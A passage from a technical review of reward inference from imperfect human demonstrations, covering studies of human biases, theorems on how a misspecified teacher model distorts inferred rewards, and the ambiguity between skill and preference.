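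The earliest demonstrations misled the fixed-skill learner most. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people practise before recording them. This is sensible for anyone using a standard learner, but it discards the attempts in which a novice's behaviour changes most.

They tested no real people and say it is still an open question whether people learn as they assumed. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict how people learn instead of choosing a learning rule themselves. The network's data came from 12 people who used hand gestures to steer a physical robot arm whose motion lagged in one direction. The researchers then used the network to plan how the arm could teach people its behaviour. The arm began by exaggerating the lag so that people would notice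 it.

In a study with another ten people, the commands people gave depended significantly on whether the robot taught them (p = .001), and Tian and colleagues conclude that the teaching helped people become better operators. They measured how far each command was from the best one, for goals that everyone knew in advance. A robot may therefore be able to shorten the period in which a novice is hard to interpret, but the study does not show that it would then infer the novice's preferences more accurately.

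### Tests with real people

Some of the biases in these simulations also appear in experiments with people. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 50 people online which of two towers they would build with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21 points. Most people chose the stable tower. Ten people who later built towers with a real robot arm chose the stable one in 75% of trials.

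The noisy-choice model can't predict this, because it gives the better option at least a 50% chance however low β is. Kwon and colleagues' alternative distorts both probabilities and rewards, much like the optimism and loss-aversion biases combined, and it matched people's choices far more closely. But one would expect a closer match, because the alternative has more parameters and the researchers scored it on the same online choices they had fitted it to. The test with the real robot arm is more convincing, because people finished their towers faster when the robot used the alternative model to predict which cup they would take (p < .05).

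The people knew how many points each tower was worth, so the study tested predictions of behaviour rather than inferences about rewards. But its results suggest that a learner that didn't know the points, and assumed that people go by the average, would wrongly conclude from the majority's choice that the unstable tower was worth less than 100 points to them.

The bias may also disappear when more is at stake. In a driving questionnaire with 30 people, most said they would stop at a yellow light even when it had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was better on average. When the researchers made one option much better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time. A learner that applied the same correction to every choice could therefore introduce new errors.

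Researchers have also found that people are biased by mistaken beliefs about how the world works. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. A model of the physics inferred from the players' actions explained those actions better than the game's real physics did. The study used this model to help people land, but it used only simulated teachers to test whether such a model improves reward inference.

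Hong and colleagues came closer to testing reward inference with human errors. Their teacher was a program trained to imitate ten people who had played Lunar Lander. As the learner's model of this teacher became more accurate, the error in the inferred reward fell. This supports the advice to model people's actual behaviour, but the program was trained on all ten people together, so its errors may not resemble those of any one of them.

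Another approach is to compare algorithms' inferences with people's. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this with human subjects who judged somebody else's preferences from that person's behaviour. Models that allowed for biases came closer to the subjects' judgements, and the subjects did not simply assume that people value most what they choose most often. But the subjects could be wrong about the other person, and the paper calls for better standards than human judgement.

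None of these studies tests Chan and colleagues' first finding on people. Chan and colleagues suggest that it might be worth training people to demonstrate short-sightedly, so that their behaviour reveals more. An experiment could give participants a known reward, ask half of them to plan only a few steps ahead, and compare the rewards inferred from the two groups. The learner would need a model of how people follow that instruction, since they may not behave like a program with a fixed horizon.

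## How far a wrong model of the teacher can mislead

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a roughly correct model of a biased teacher was often good enough, while a badly wrong one could be worse than having no data. No model of a person will be exactly right, and Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They also give a condition that rules this out.

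### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues measure how wrong the model is with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi^*$ stands for the teacher's real choice probabilities in a situation $s$ and $\tilde\pi$ for the ones the learner assumes, the divergence is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence between the teacher and the model measures how much the model underestimates the probability of the teacher's actual choices, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over those choices. It is zero if the model is exactly right and infinite if the teacher ever does something to which the model gives zero probability. If a learner expects someone to carry a mug by the long route on 73% of trips and the person does so on 64%, the divergence is 0.02.

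The worst-case divergence is the largest divergence in any situation, under any reward the teacher might have. The average divergence uses only the true reward and weights each situation by how often the teacher visits it.

Hong and colleagues measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, such as feature weights. They don't use regret because nobody knows where the robot will work, and in some environments a tiny difference between rewards causes a huge loss. They also assume that a learner with the correct model would recover the true reward from the same demonstrations. Their results therefore cover only the harm done by a wrong model, not by too few demonstrations.

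### A nearly correct model and a very wrong reward

The instability theorem applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, such as how far from a laptop to carry a mug. Take any model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small. Some teacher within that limit could have given those demonstrations while holding a very different reward from the one the learner infers. The theorem puts the squared error at more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. (This is slightly too strong. If the candidates run from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed a quarter. The proof supports a quarter, which is bad enough.)

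To construct this teacher, Hong and colleagues start with the demonstrations and the reward the learner infers from them, then pick a second reward far from the first. The teacher behaves exactly as the model predicts for every reward except the second. Under that reward, the teacher is much more likely than the model predicts to choose the recorded actions or actions in a narrow band around each. A learner with the correct model would therefore infer the second reward. Narrowing the bands makes the divergence arbitrarily small, because the teacher rarely acts inside them.

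For example, suppose a robot records one trip that passes 30 cm from a laptop. Under its model, people who like to keep their distance are ten times as likely to make this trip as people who like to stay close, so the odds are 10 to 1 for "keep away". The model gives people who like to stay close a one-in-a-million chance of passing within an extremely narrow band around 30 cm. If their real chance is one in a thousand, the correct odds are about 100 to 1 for "stay close". The divergence between the model and their real behavior is only 0.006, because they do something else on 999 trips out of 1,000.

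The construction is adversarial because it builds the teacher around demonstrations that already exist. A real person has no reason to develop a bias at the exact points a robot recorded. The theorem requires every recorded action to be the teacher's most probable one, but with continuous actions this doesn't guarantee that the demonstrations are typical of the teacher. The highest point of a probability curve can be a spike containing almost none of the probability, so a second demonstration by the same person would almost certainly miss it. Hong and colleagues point out both weaknesses and consider the scenario unlikely in practice.

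### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The stability theorem limits the expected squared error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence}.$$

It requires both the real and the assumed policy to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with constant $c$. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere by at least $c$, so it can't have two peaks or a flat stretch.

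Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They also give a case that breaks this rule, in which a person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid and the reward parameter can be anything from 0 to 10. Going up is the best move if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A learner that sees the person go up can't tell whether the value is low or high, and a compromise of 5 would be wrong in both cases.

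If $c$ is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most (2/0.5) × 0.02 = 0.08, so the typical error is at most about 0.28.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from a short argument. The learner picks the reward under which its model fits the demonstrations best. This reward can fit better than the true one by no more than the divergence, because no model predicts the teacher better than the teacher's own probabilities do. If the true reward is at distance $d$ from the learner's choice, log-concavity means it fits worse by at least $(c/2)d^2$, so $(c/2)d^2$ can't exceed the divergence. The argument requires only that the learner's model be strongly log-concave. The published proof is longer, and at one point it treats an average over the teacher's real actions as a divergence between two policies for a different reward.

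The guarantee is less useful when $c$ is small. In the choice between two routes with $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the long route. It is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as the choice becomes predictable. Suppose the learner considers reward gaps between −2 and 2, which makes $c$ 0.105. The person from the first example has a true gap of 1 but takes the long route on only 64% of trips, so the learner infers a gap of 0.58. The squared error is 0.18, and the bound is 0.38. If the learner considers gaps between −5 and 5, it makes the same mistake, but $c$ drops to 0.007 and the bound rises to 6. The guarantee is therefore weak when the learner considers rewards that would make a teacher's choices nearly perfect.

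### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Two corollaries replace the divergence with the size of a specific bias. The first covers teachers who choose noisily but have false beliefs about what their actions do:

$$\text{average divergence} \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\Delta_P$ adds up the differences between the teacher's beliefs and the learner's assumptions about where an action leads, and takes the largest total for any action. The second corollary covers short-sighted teachers, whose discount factor $\gamma^*$ differs from the assumed $\tilde\gamma$:

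$$\text{average divergence} \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|.$$

The first bound halves if the false belief is half as large, and the second shrinks towards zero as the two discount factors get closer. But the constants are very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, as in Hong and colleagues' grid worlds, the bound is 500 for a teacher whose factor is 0.97. This must still be multiplied by $2/c$ to bound the squared reward error, which can't exceed 4 in those grid worlds. The corollaries show that the harm vanishes as the bias does, but a designer can't use them to work out how small the bias must be.

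### Grid worlds and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of natural biases in simulations on three grid worlds of eight by four cells. The teacher could try to reach a goal worth 3, at the risk of getting trapped in lava, or stop at a waypoint worth 1. On 30% of moves, the teacher went in a direction other than the intended one. The learner knew everything except the goal's reward, and considered 64 possible values for it between 1 and 4.

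Some teachers underestimated the risk of slipping and preferred the dangerous route to the goal. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The learner treated all of them as noisy but unbiased. The researchers calculated exactly how often each teacher would visit each cell, so the results contain no sampling error.

Small divergences led to small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one layout, misjudging the risk of slipping increased the reward error faster than in the other layouts, but it also changed the teacher's behaviour more.

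The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander with continuous controls. The unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad, for which the learner considered 32 values from 0 to 1. Some simulated teachers misjudged how strongly the engines would push the lander sideways. Others had completed only part of their training, to imitate people who are still learning. The researchers repeated each inference on ten datasets of 10,000 observations each.

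The test described earlier, in which a program imitates ten human players, used simplified controls. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off to one side. The learner's model of the teacher combined near-optimal play with the imitation program, and as the researchers increased the program's share, the divergence and the reward error both fell. When they instead had the learner assume near-optimal play and made the teacher more human, the divergence and the reward error again moved together.

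This is encouraging, but mixing in the imitation program is an unusually easy way to improve a model. Each step moves the model straight towards the teacher's actual behaviour, and the last step reaches it. A psychologist improving a model of human players might account for the players' misjudgement of gravity but miss another bias that partly offsets it. The learner also had to infer only one number in every experiment. Hong and colleagues plot the errors without giving their values and report no estimate of $c$, so the experiments don't show whether the stability theorem's condition held.

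### Why treating bias as noise can still do harm

Chan and colleagues found that misreading a bias as noise can be worse than learning nothing. The stability theorem is compatible with this finding because it allows a large reward error when the divergence is large. In the earlier example, the teacher looks only four steps ahead, so they go to a near reward worth 1 and miss a far one worth 4. A noisy-choice model with $\beta = 1$ gives this choice a probability of less than 5%, so the divergence is about 3. Even with $c = 0.5$, the bound on the reward error would be about 12, compared with 0.08 for a divergence of 0.02.

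If the near reward is the one worth 4, the divergence between the same teacher and model is only 0.05. The average divergence therefore depends on the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. A designer can measure it on tasks with known rewards, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase, but it may be larger on other tasks.

### Which mistakes a model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask whether a learner with unlimited data and a wrong model of the teacher will still infer a reward that favours the right behaviour. They do not assume that a single reward fits the data best.

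A learner that uses the noisy-choice model will still find the right optimal behaviour as long as the teacher takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of the remaining errors. A learner that assumes a perfect teacher has no such guarantee if its model is wrong in any way. Ranking all possible behaviours correctly is harder, and for this the noisy-choice model works only if its sole mistake is a wrong $\beta$.

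Suppose a teacher takes the best of three routes on 50% of trips, the second-best on 20% and the worst on 30%. A learner that uses the noisy-choice model will identify the best route but rank the worst above the second-best. As in the example from Gleave and colleagues, this mistake does no harm until the best route is blocked.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or account of what actions do. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong value would still lead to similar behaviour, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that this isn't guaranteed.

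The STARC distance measures how differently two rewards rank all possible policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if the rewards are nearly unrelated. If the discount factor in the model of the teacher is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and the true reward can be 0.5 or more in any environment where actions make a difference.

The explanation relies on rewards that cancel out under the assumed discount factor but not under the real one. For example, a person can go straight to a goal worth 0.5 or take a detour. The person has a discount factor of 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91. The person doesn't care about anything on the detour and, with $\beta = 1$, goes straight on 62% of trips. The learner can explain this perfectly with a detour worth nothing, or equally well with a reward of 91 at the start of the detour and a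 loss of 100 one step later, because 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0. But with the person's real discount factor, the second explanation makes the detour worth 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1, which is more than the 0.5 for going straight.

Mistaken assumptions about the dynamics cause the same problem. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a teacher moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right moves the teacher straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each of these moves, another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for either diagonal, and both give the opposite scores for moves to the left. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 point under either reward, so both lead to the same behaviour. Without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that wrongly assumes the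 grid isn't slippery could therefore infer the opposite of what the teacher wants.

### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

Skalse and Abate argue that the squared distance in Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't show whether two rewards are alike. Suppose one person values the long route 0.01 more than the short one, and another values it 0.01 less. Their rewards are almost equal by that measure, and at $\beta = 1$ they behave almost identically, taking the long route on 50.25% and 49.75% of trips. But a robot optimising the first person's reward would always choose the opposite route from a robot optimising the second's.

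Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve this, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of parts that cancel out. The 2024 paper can therefore prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisy-choice model, is safe against arbitrarily small changes in the teacher's behaviour.

They also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and note that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it to hold. The criticism is fair, and Hong and colleagues themselves list their distance measure and the assumption of a single best reward as limitations.

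Much of the disagreement comes from which rewards the learner may consider. In Hong and colleagues' grid worlds, it had to infer one number. If it could assign a separate reward to every combination of cell, action and next cell, it would have to infer up to 5,120, and large rewards could cancel out in many ways. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would choose the detour worth nothing and make no mistake in that example. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might remove some of their negative results, provided the true reward remains among the candidates. One such restriction is to define the reward as a weighted sum of a few well-chosen features, but this brings back the risk of missing a feature.

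Their theorems are also about the worst case. A single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with almost every other reward. The theorems show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, but not how often the inference goes wrong.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) brings these results together and adds that even a correct model of the teacher can leave the reward ambiguous. With the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the robot learned, but it can matter if the environment changes.

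Hong and colleagues' corollary on short-sightedness assumes a fixed discount factor, so it also leaves out hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience. Behavioural research suggests that people do discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

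### Results from 2025 and 2026

According to the 2024 sensitivity paper, a wrong model is safe exactly when, for every reward the teacher might have, the teacher behaves as the model predicts for someone with a similar reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar assumption, that a nearby reward explains the teacher's behaviour, and shows that the learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the teacher's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This condition holds for a novice who handles a mug like a slightly less cautious person, but not for one who cares about the laptop yet neglects it, because the reward that best explains the trips gives the laptop no weight.

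Teachers who are still learning are harder to interpret than Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander results suggest. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies "no-regret" teachers, whose average loss relative to the best fixed behaviour shrinks to zero over time. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others, because their mistakes need not follow their preferences. If their behaviour is close to the noisy-choice model, the paper gives a bound on the largest error in the inferred reward, which depends on how often they visited each situation.

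*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the sampling error that Hong and colleagues set aside. It bounds the gap between the learner's predictions of behaviour and the teacher's real behaviour. One term in the bound covers the mismatch between the teacher and the best available model, and others cover limited data and imperfect optimisation. The data term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the mismatch term stays the same. The bound applies only to predicted behaviour, so bounding the error in the learned reward would require a further condition, such as strong log-concavity.

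A learner that knows what the teacher wrongly believes can sometimes avoid being misled. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a person evaluates pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. If the learner knows how the person forms beliefs about the code, it can still infer the correct scores in some such cases.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work by Hong and colleagues and by Skalse and Abate as evidence that models of the teacher are brittle. Its method learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples where the reward is known, so nobody has to write down a model of the teacher. Those examples would still have to come from people who make the same kinds of mistakes as the robot's eventual users. A method trained on experts steering a robot arm would have little basis for interpreting a novice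 who accidentally swings a mug over a laptop.

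## Telling a clumsy teacher from one with different goals

When a teacher swings a mug over a laptop, the robot can attribute the movement to poor skill or to a preference for short routes. Most methods assume the teacher's skill level or measure it beforehand on a task with a known goal. Inferring skill and preference from the same behaviour is harder, and it is impossible without some assumption about how the teacher's preferences affect their actions.

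### Two people who make the same choices

Because only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters the noisy-choice formula, dividing $\beta$ by any positive number $k$ and multiplying all the reward weights by $k$ leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose Ann is careless but has strong preferences, while Ben is careful but has weak ones:

| | β | Weight for keeping the mug upright | Weight for going around the laptop | Trips with the mug upright | Trips around the laptop |
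|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 73% |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |

They also make the same choices when the two goals conflict. A robot can infer that each of them cares twice as much about the tilt as about the laptop. That is enough to carry either person's mug well, but not to tell which of them is careless. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in competitive games.

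The scale matters when a robot serves more than one person. If Ben preferred the short route by 0.5, Ann's preference for the long one would be four times as strong. But a robot that assumed the same $\beta$ for both would infer equally strong preferences that cancel out.

Offering something of known value can reveal the difference between Ann and Ben. Suppose each gets 1 point for taking the short route, and a point is worth 1 unit of reward to both. Ann's net preference for the long route falls from 2 to 1, so she still takes it on 62% of trips. Ben's falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so he takes it on only 27%.

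A task with a known goal can also fix the scale, as long as the person is equally reliable on other tasks. In *Incremental Estimation of Users' Expertise Level*, Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues (2019) assumed that the user was trying to complete a given task as well as possible, and estimated expertise from how far the user's actions fell short of the best ones. Several tasks with unknown rewards don't fix the scale, because the same $k$ can rescale all the rewards.

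Observing a teacher on several tasks helps more with the other ambiguity described earlier, in which gains and later losses cancel out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the proof that behaviour in one environment can't rule out rewards with these cancelling terms, however much data the learner has. For one class of control problems, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which observing two agents with the same reward, but different dynamics or discount rates, reveals that reward up to a constant.

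### Inferring skill and preference together

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) drops the assumption that the person's goal is known. It offers two ways to infer both the goal and the person's expertise from demonstrations that may be poor. The discrete method lists possible rewards and skill levels and calculates the probability of every pairing. The continuous method searches all possible rewards and skill levels for the pair that best explains the demonstrations.

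As an invented example of the discrete method, suppose a person prefers either the short or the long route by 1 unit, and is either careful ($\beta = 3$) or careless ($\beta = 0.5$). The robot starts by giving all four combinations equal probability.

| Trips observed | Careful, prefers short | Careless, prefers short | Careful, prefers long | Careless, prefers long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short | 48% | 31% | 2% | 19% |
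| One short, one long | 8% | 42% | 8% | 42% |
| Six short, four long | 0.2% | 73% | under 0.1% | 27% |
| Ten short | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The robot infers from the person's inconsistent choices that they are careless, so it is more cautious about concluding which route they prefer. After six short trips and four long ones, it is 73% sure that the person prefers the short route. A robot that assumed the person was careful would be 99.8% sure.

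The last row shows the main weakness of this approach, which is that estimating $\beta$ can reveal scattered errors but not consistent ones. Someone who wants to go around the laptop, but whose controls pull every trip over it, looks like a careful person who prefers the short route.

The paper tests its methods in simulation and on data from six real users. For one user, the probabilities had two peaks, meaning that two combinations of skill and preference explained the demonstrations well. The second row of the example also has two peaks. A robot that keeps track of both peaks can ask a question to decide between them, whereas a search for the single best explanation would miss one.

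The discrete method fixes the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. Ann and Ben then both get weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a $\beta$ of 3. (The paper's $\beta$ is reversed, with zero for a perfect teacher.) This makes the answer unique but doesn't reveal who is careless, because the estimated "expertise" mixes skill with strength of preference. That is harmless if the robot only has to carry the mug well, but Carreno-Medrano and colleagues want robots to adjust their assistance to the user's skill. A robot that used this estimate to do so would give careless Ann and careful Ben the same amount of help.

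A learner with several teachers can also compare them, as the imitation learning methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* extends this to rewards by allowing for both a bias in the reward each person pursues and random variation in their actions. It aims to derive one optimal policy from everyone's demonstrations, which is useful if they all want the same thing. But a person with different goals would look like someone with a biased reward.

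### One behaviour, opposite preferences

These methods all restrict how a teacher can turn a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without such a restriction. Their argument has five premises:

1. Behaviour comes from a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns what a person wants into what they do, including all their biases.
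2. The observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer adds nothing.
3. Every possible reward fits this behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into exactly these actions.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as any explanation can be.
5. The combination that people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones.

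They conclude that behaviour and simplicity together can't identify what a person wants.

The third premise has a very short proof: a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. For example, a person who always carries the mug around the laptop fits all of these descriptions:

| What the person wants | How the person plans | What a robot would do to serve that reward |
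|---|---|---|
| Coffee kept away from the laptop | Picks the best route | Go around the laptop |
| Coffee held over the laptop | Picks the worst route | Go over the laptop |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what they do | Picks the most rewarding action at each moment | Copy the person, mistakes included |

The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

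In the fourth premise, the simplicity of a combination of planner and reward is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a program for any such combination gives the behaviour, and a few more instructions turn that behaviour into "want nothing and do this". The program for this combination is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one that fits the behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also takes only a few instructions. The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, since one could invent a language that encodes the reasonable combination as a single character.

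Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the person who wants nothing takes no longer to simulate than the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, because wanting nothing is the simplest possible reward and picking the most rewarding action at each moment is a very simple way to plan.

The sign reversal is closely related to the scale ambiguity. Ben's choices fit a $\beta$ of 2 and a laptop weight of 0.5 as well as they fit a $\beta$ of −2 and a weight of −0.5. Researchers rarely notice this because they require $\beta$ to be at least zero. That requirement is sensible, but it is an assumption about people that a robot could not learn by watching Ben.

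### The weakest premise

Armstrong and Mindermann prove versions of the third and fourth premises but present the fifth as a conjecture, for which they give several reasons. A reasonable account of a person must specify how strong each bias is, which takes a lot of information. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so a reasonable account must contain information that is not in the behaviour. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wishes from biases.

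These are good reasons to think that the reasonable account is complicated, but they are weaker evidence that a simpler program could produce the same behaviour, which is what the premise requires. If people pursue goals with biased planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those goals and biases. An account in which the person "wants nothing" would still need that program to generate the behaviour, plus instructions to ignore the reward.

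The sign reversal does not depend on the fifth premise. Even if the reasonable account were the shortest of all, its opposite would be almost as short, because "pick the highest score" and "pick the lowest score" take about the same number of instructions. The true account might not be the shorter one. The central conclusion that a robot needs some assumption it didn't get from watching behaviour therefore holds even if the conjecture is false.

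Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and say their result is no reason for despair. People routinely judge each other's preferences and irrationality, and their judgements often agree. They must therefore share such assumptions, and researchers could try to identify the smallest set that works.

### Using what psychologists know

Two years before the impossibility argument appeared in print, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* showed that a robot could jointly infer a person's preferences, beliefs, noise and impatience if it knew which biases to expect. The paper models impatience as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$.

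In their main example, a person walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and stops there instead. Suppose $k = 1$, the donuts are worth 6 and are 4 steps away, and the café is worth 10 and is 6 steps away. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 10/7 ≈ 1.4 and the donuts 6/5 = 1.2, so the person sets off for the café. One step from the donut shop, the donuts have a discounted value of 6/2 = 3 and the café 10/4 = 2.5, so the person gives in.

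A learner that knows about this bias can infer from the walk both which place the person prefers and roughly how strongly. If the café were worth less than 8.4, the person would have headed for the donuts from the start, and if it were worth more than 12, they would have resisted them.

Someone who expects to be tempted by the donut shop might take a longer route to avoid it. But if the longer route passes a closed noodle shop, the person may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The choice of route could also be a random mistake. The learner considers all of these explanations in combination, because a taste for noodles explains the route only if the person believed the noodle shop was open.

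In another example, someone goes to the donut shop twice and the café once. A model without impatience infers that they prefer donuts. The full model gives a 59% chance that they prefer the café, and this rises if the learner assigns a lower probability to very noisy choices. Although 59% is only slightly better than even, it reflects the uncertainty better than a firm conclusion that they prefer donuts.

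In one of the paper's comparisons with human judgement, 120 people rated explanations of the walks after seeing two other walks that suggested a preference for the café. In line with the model, they gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

The model avoids the impossibility result because it considers only a short list of possible people, which includes impatient and misinformed people but nobody who tries to fail. A bias missing from the list could still mislead it, and some ambiguity remains even within the list. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the general result that behaviour alone doesn't identify rewards, beliefs and discounting together. But when the reward is known, an observer can infer a person's beliefs from their choices, given reasonable restrictions on those beliefs.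 For example, an observer could do this for a player who is serving if the player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.

### Learning the biases from data

Because nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows about impatience, but not that people underestimate how long tasks take, might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

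They still had to make some assumptions. They assumed that the teacher plans the same way across similar tasks, but this alone doesn't rule out a teacher who minimises the opposite reward. So they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks or that the teacher is close to optimal.

The learned planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs what the teacher would do in every cell. When some rewards are known, the researchers first train the network on 7,000 examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it. They then freeze the network and adjust the unknown rewards in another 1,000 tasks until its output matches the teacher's behaviour. When no rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together on 8,000 examples.

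The tests used 12 simulated teachers in grid worlds of 14 by 14 cells. One planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, and two misjudged how likely their moves were to go wrong. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner earns by following the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum, so it measures behaviour. The two middle columns average the published results for each group:

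| How the learner modelled the teacher | Teachers without noise | Noisy teachers | All teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on noisy choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that started near-optimal, no known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that expects a near-perfect teacher | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

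Learning the planner did better on average than either standard assumption. But for the six teachers without noise, five of whom had a systematic bias, the learned planners did no better than assuming perfect planning, or only barely better. A learner that knew only whether each teacher was noisy, and picked the matching standard assumption, would average 85.7%. That is less than one point below the network without known rewards and about four points below the one with them. Most of the advantage over a single fixed assumption therefore came from adapting to noise. The main exceptions were the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the network with known rewards scored over 98% and the noisy-choice network about 76%.

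Shah and colleagues also stress that a neural network is an inaccurate planner. With a perfect teacher, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. The table supports this conclusion for teachers without noise. With noisy teachers, the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones because it severely overrated the teacher, expecting almost no mistakes. The study did not include an exact planner that expected the right amount of noise, which would have been a stronger competitor.

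Without known rewards or the assumption that the teacher is close to optimal, training the network and rewards together led to a score of 2.6%. Yet the same method was the best at predicting what a perfect teacher would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, at 72.4% compared with 63.6% for the version that started by assuming a near-optimal teacher. Testing inferred rewards by how well they predict the teacher would therefore have favoured the worst one. As the impossibility argument implies, a robot can predict people well and still be badly wrong about what they want.

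All the teachers were simulated, and the learner was given complete policies, including what each teacher would do in cells they might never reach. A household robot will not get thousands of complete policies from its owner. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground that combines data with knowledge of human biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* later returned to the idea of learning from tasks with known rewards.

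### Evidence from how a decision is made

Two people can make the same choice for opposite reasons, and information about their reasoning may distinguish them. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a player holds a full house that loses only if her opponent has four tens. This is unlikely given the cards, but he is playing very confidently, and she calls.

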